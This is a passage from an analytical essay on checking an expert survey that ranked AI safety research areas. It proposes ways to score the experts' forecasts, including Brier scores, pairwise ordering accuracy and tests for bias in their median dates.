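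The experts judged whether solving a problem would reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion. They didn't forecast incidents, and an incident below that threshold doesn't test their judgement. Their doubts about progress assumed an extra $10 million of spending. Nobody has reported whether these areas received it, and the two-year period will end between December 2026 and March 2027.

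A third difficulty is that a long list gives readers many chances to find a match. The same incidents could count in favour of the survey's fourth-ranked area, overseeing agents, or its fifth, tests of hacking ability. Suppose a reader accepts any of five areas as relevant and calls the ranking a success if at least one is in the top 20 of the 76. A random ranking would pass that test 79% of the time, so passing it is almost no evidence of skill.

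A failure would be equally hard to interpret. If experts give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in ten. Telling which requires a set of such forecasts. For now, the incidents are a good reason for planners to revisit the ranking and to ask for a proper estimate of how long it takes to contain agents reliably.

### How to score lead-time estimates

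A fair test has to begin before the events, with questions that specify a date, such as "What is the chance that an independent institute reports this result by 31 December 2027?" The organisers should store every expert's dated answers in a record that can't be edited later. If they keep only the group's median, nobody can check whether a dissenter was right, as somebody may have been about cloning.

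The organisers also have to agree in advance who decides whether an event has happened. In the Japanese figures, the same topics can look mostly successful or mostly unsuccessful depending on how the judges treat partial results. It would be better to define "partly" in writing for each question and have two outsiders judge independently. If they disagree, a third can decide, and the organisers should publish the disputed cases.

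For a question with a deadline, a simple measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability that the expert gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that one expert puts the median wait at five years and another at two and a half, both with lognormal distributions in which the 90% date is two and a half times the median. These are their scores after three years:

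| | Chance given of the event within three years | Score if it happened | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five years | 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Median of two and a half years | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

This method works even when the event hasn't happened yet. Many of the events that take longest will still be pending when the organisers check, and leaving them out would distort the result. If the first expert gave the same forecast for ten problems and was perfectly calibrated, about two of the ten events would happen within three years, both earlier than her median. An analyst who looked only at those two would wrongly conclude that her estimates are always too late.

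Preparation time is counted from when serious work begins, so the organisers should also record when a team started, how many people it had and what AI tools it used. An expert who estimated "three years with 20 researchers" isn't wrong if five researchers take six years. The organisers should score her estimate only if the actual conditions were close to those she specified.

A panel's ordering needs a separate score from its dates, since the Japanese experts were much better at ordering topics than at dating them. Organisers can take every pair of events whose order is known and count how often the panel put the earlier one first. Guessing would get half right. A panel that gets 80% of the pairs right but dates every event two years too early is still useful for deciding what to do next, and a planner can correct its dates.

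The organisers need enough events to detect whether median dates are consistently too early or too late. If the dates are unbiased, each event is equally likely to come before or after its date. At least ten of 12 independent events would have to fall on the same side to make chance an unlikely explanation, since unbiased dates would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Events in AI are rarely independent, so 12 events spread over several years are a better test than 12 in the same year.

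The organisers could put the same core questions to the panel every six months and add new ones as old ones resolve. Some experts should stay for several survey waves, so that a change in the average can't come entirely from a change in membership. Each wave should include some milestones that are six to 24 months away. An estimated need date of 2035 can't be checked in time to be useful, but if several milestones arrived earlier than expected in 2027, planners would have time to shorten their lead times and start some of the work sooner.
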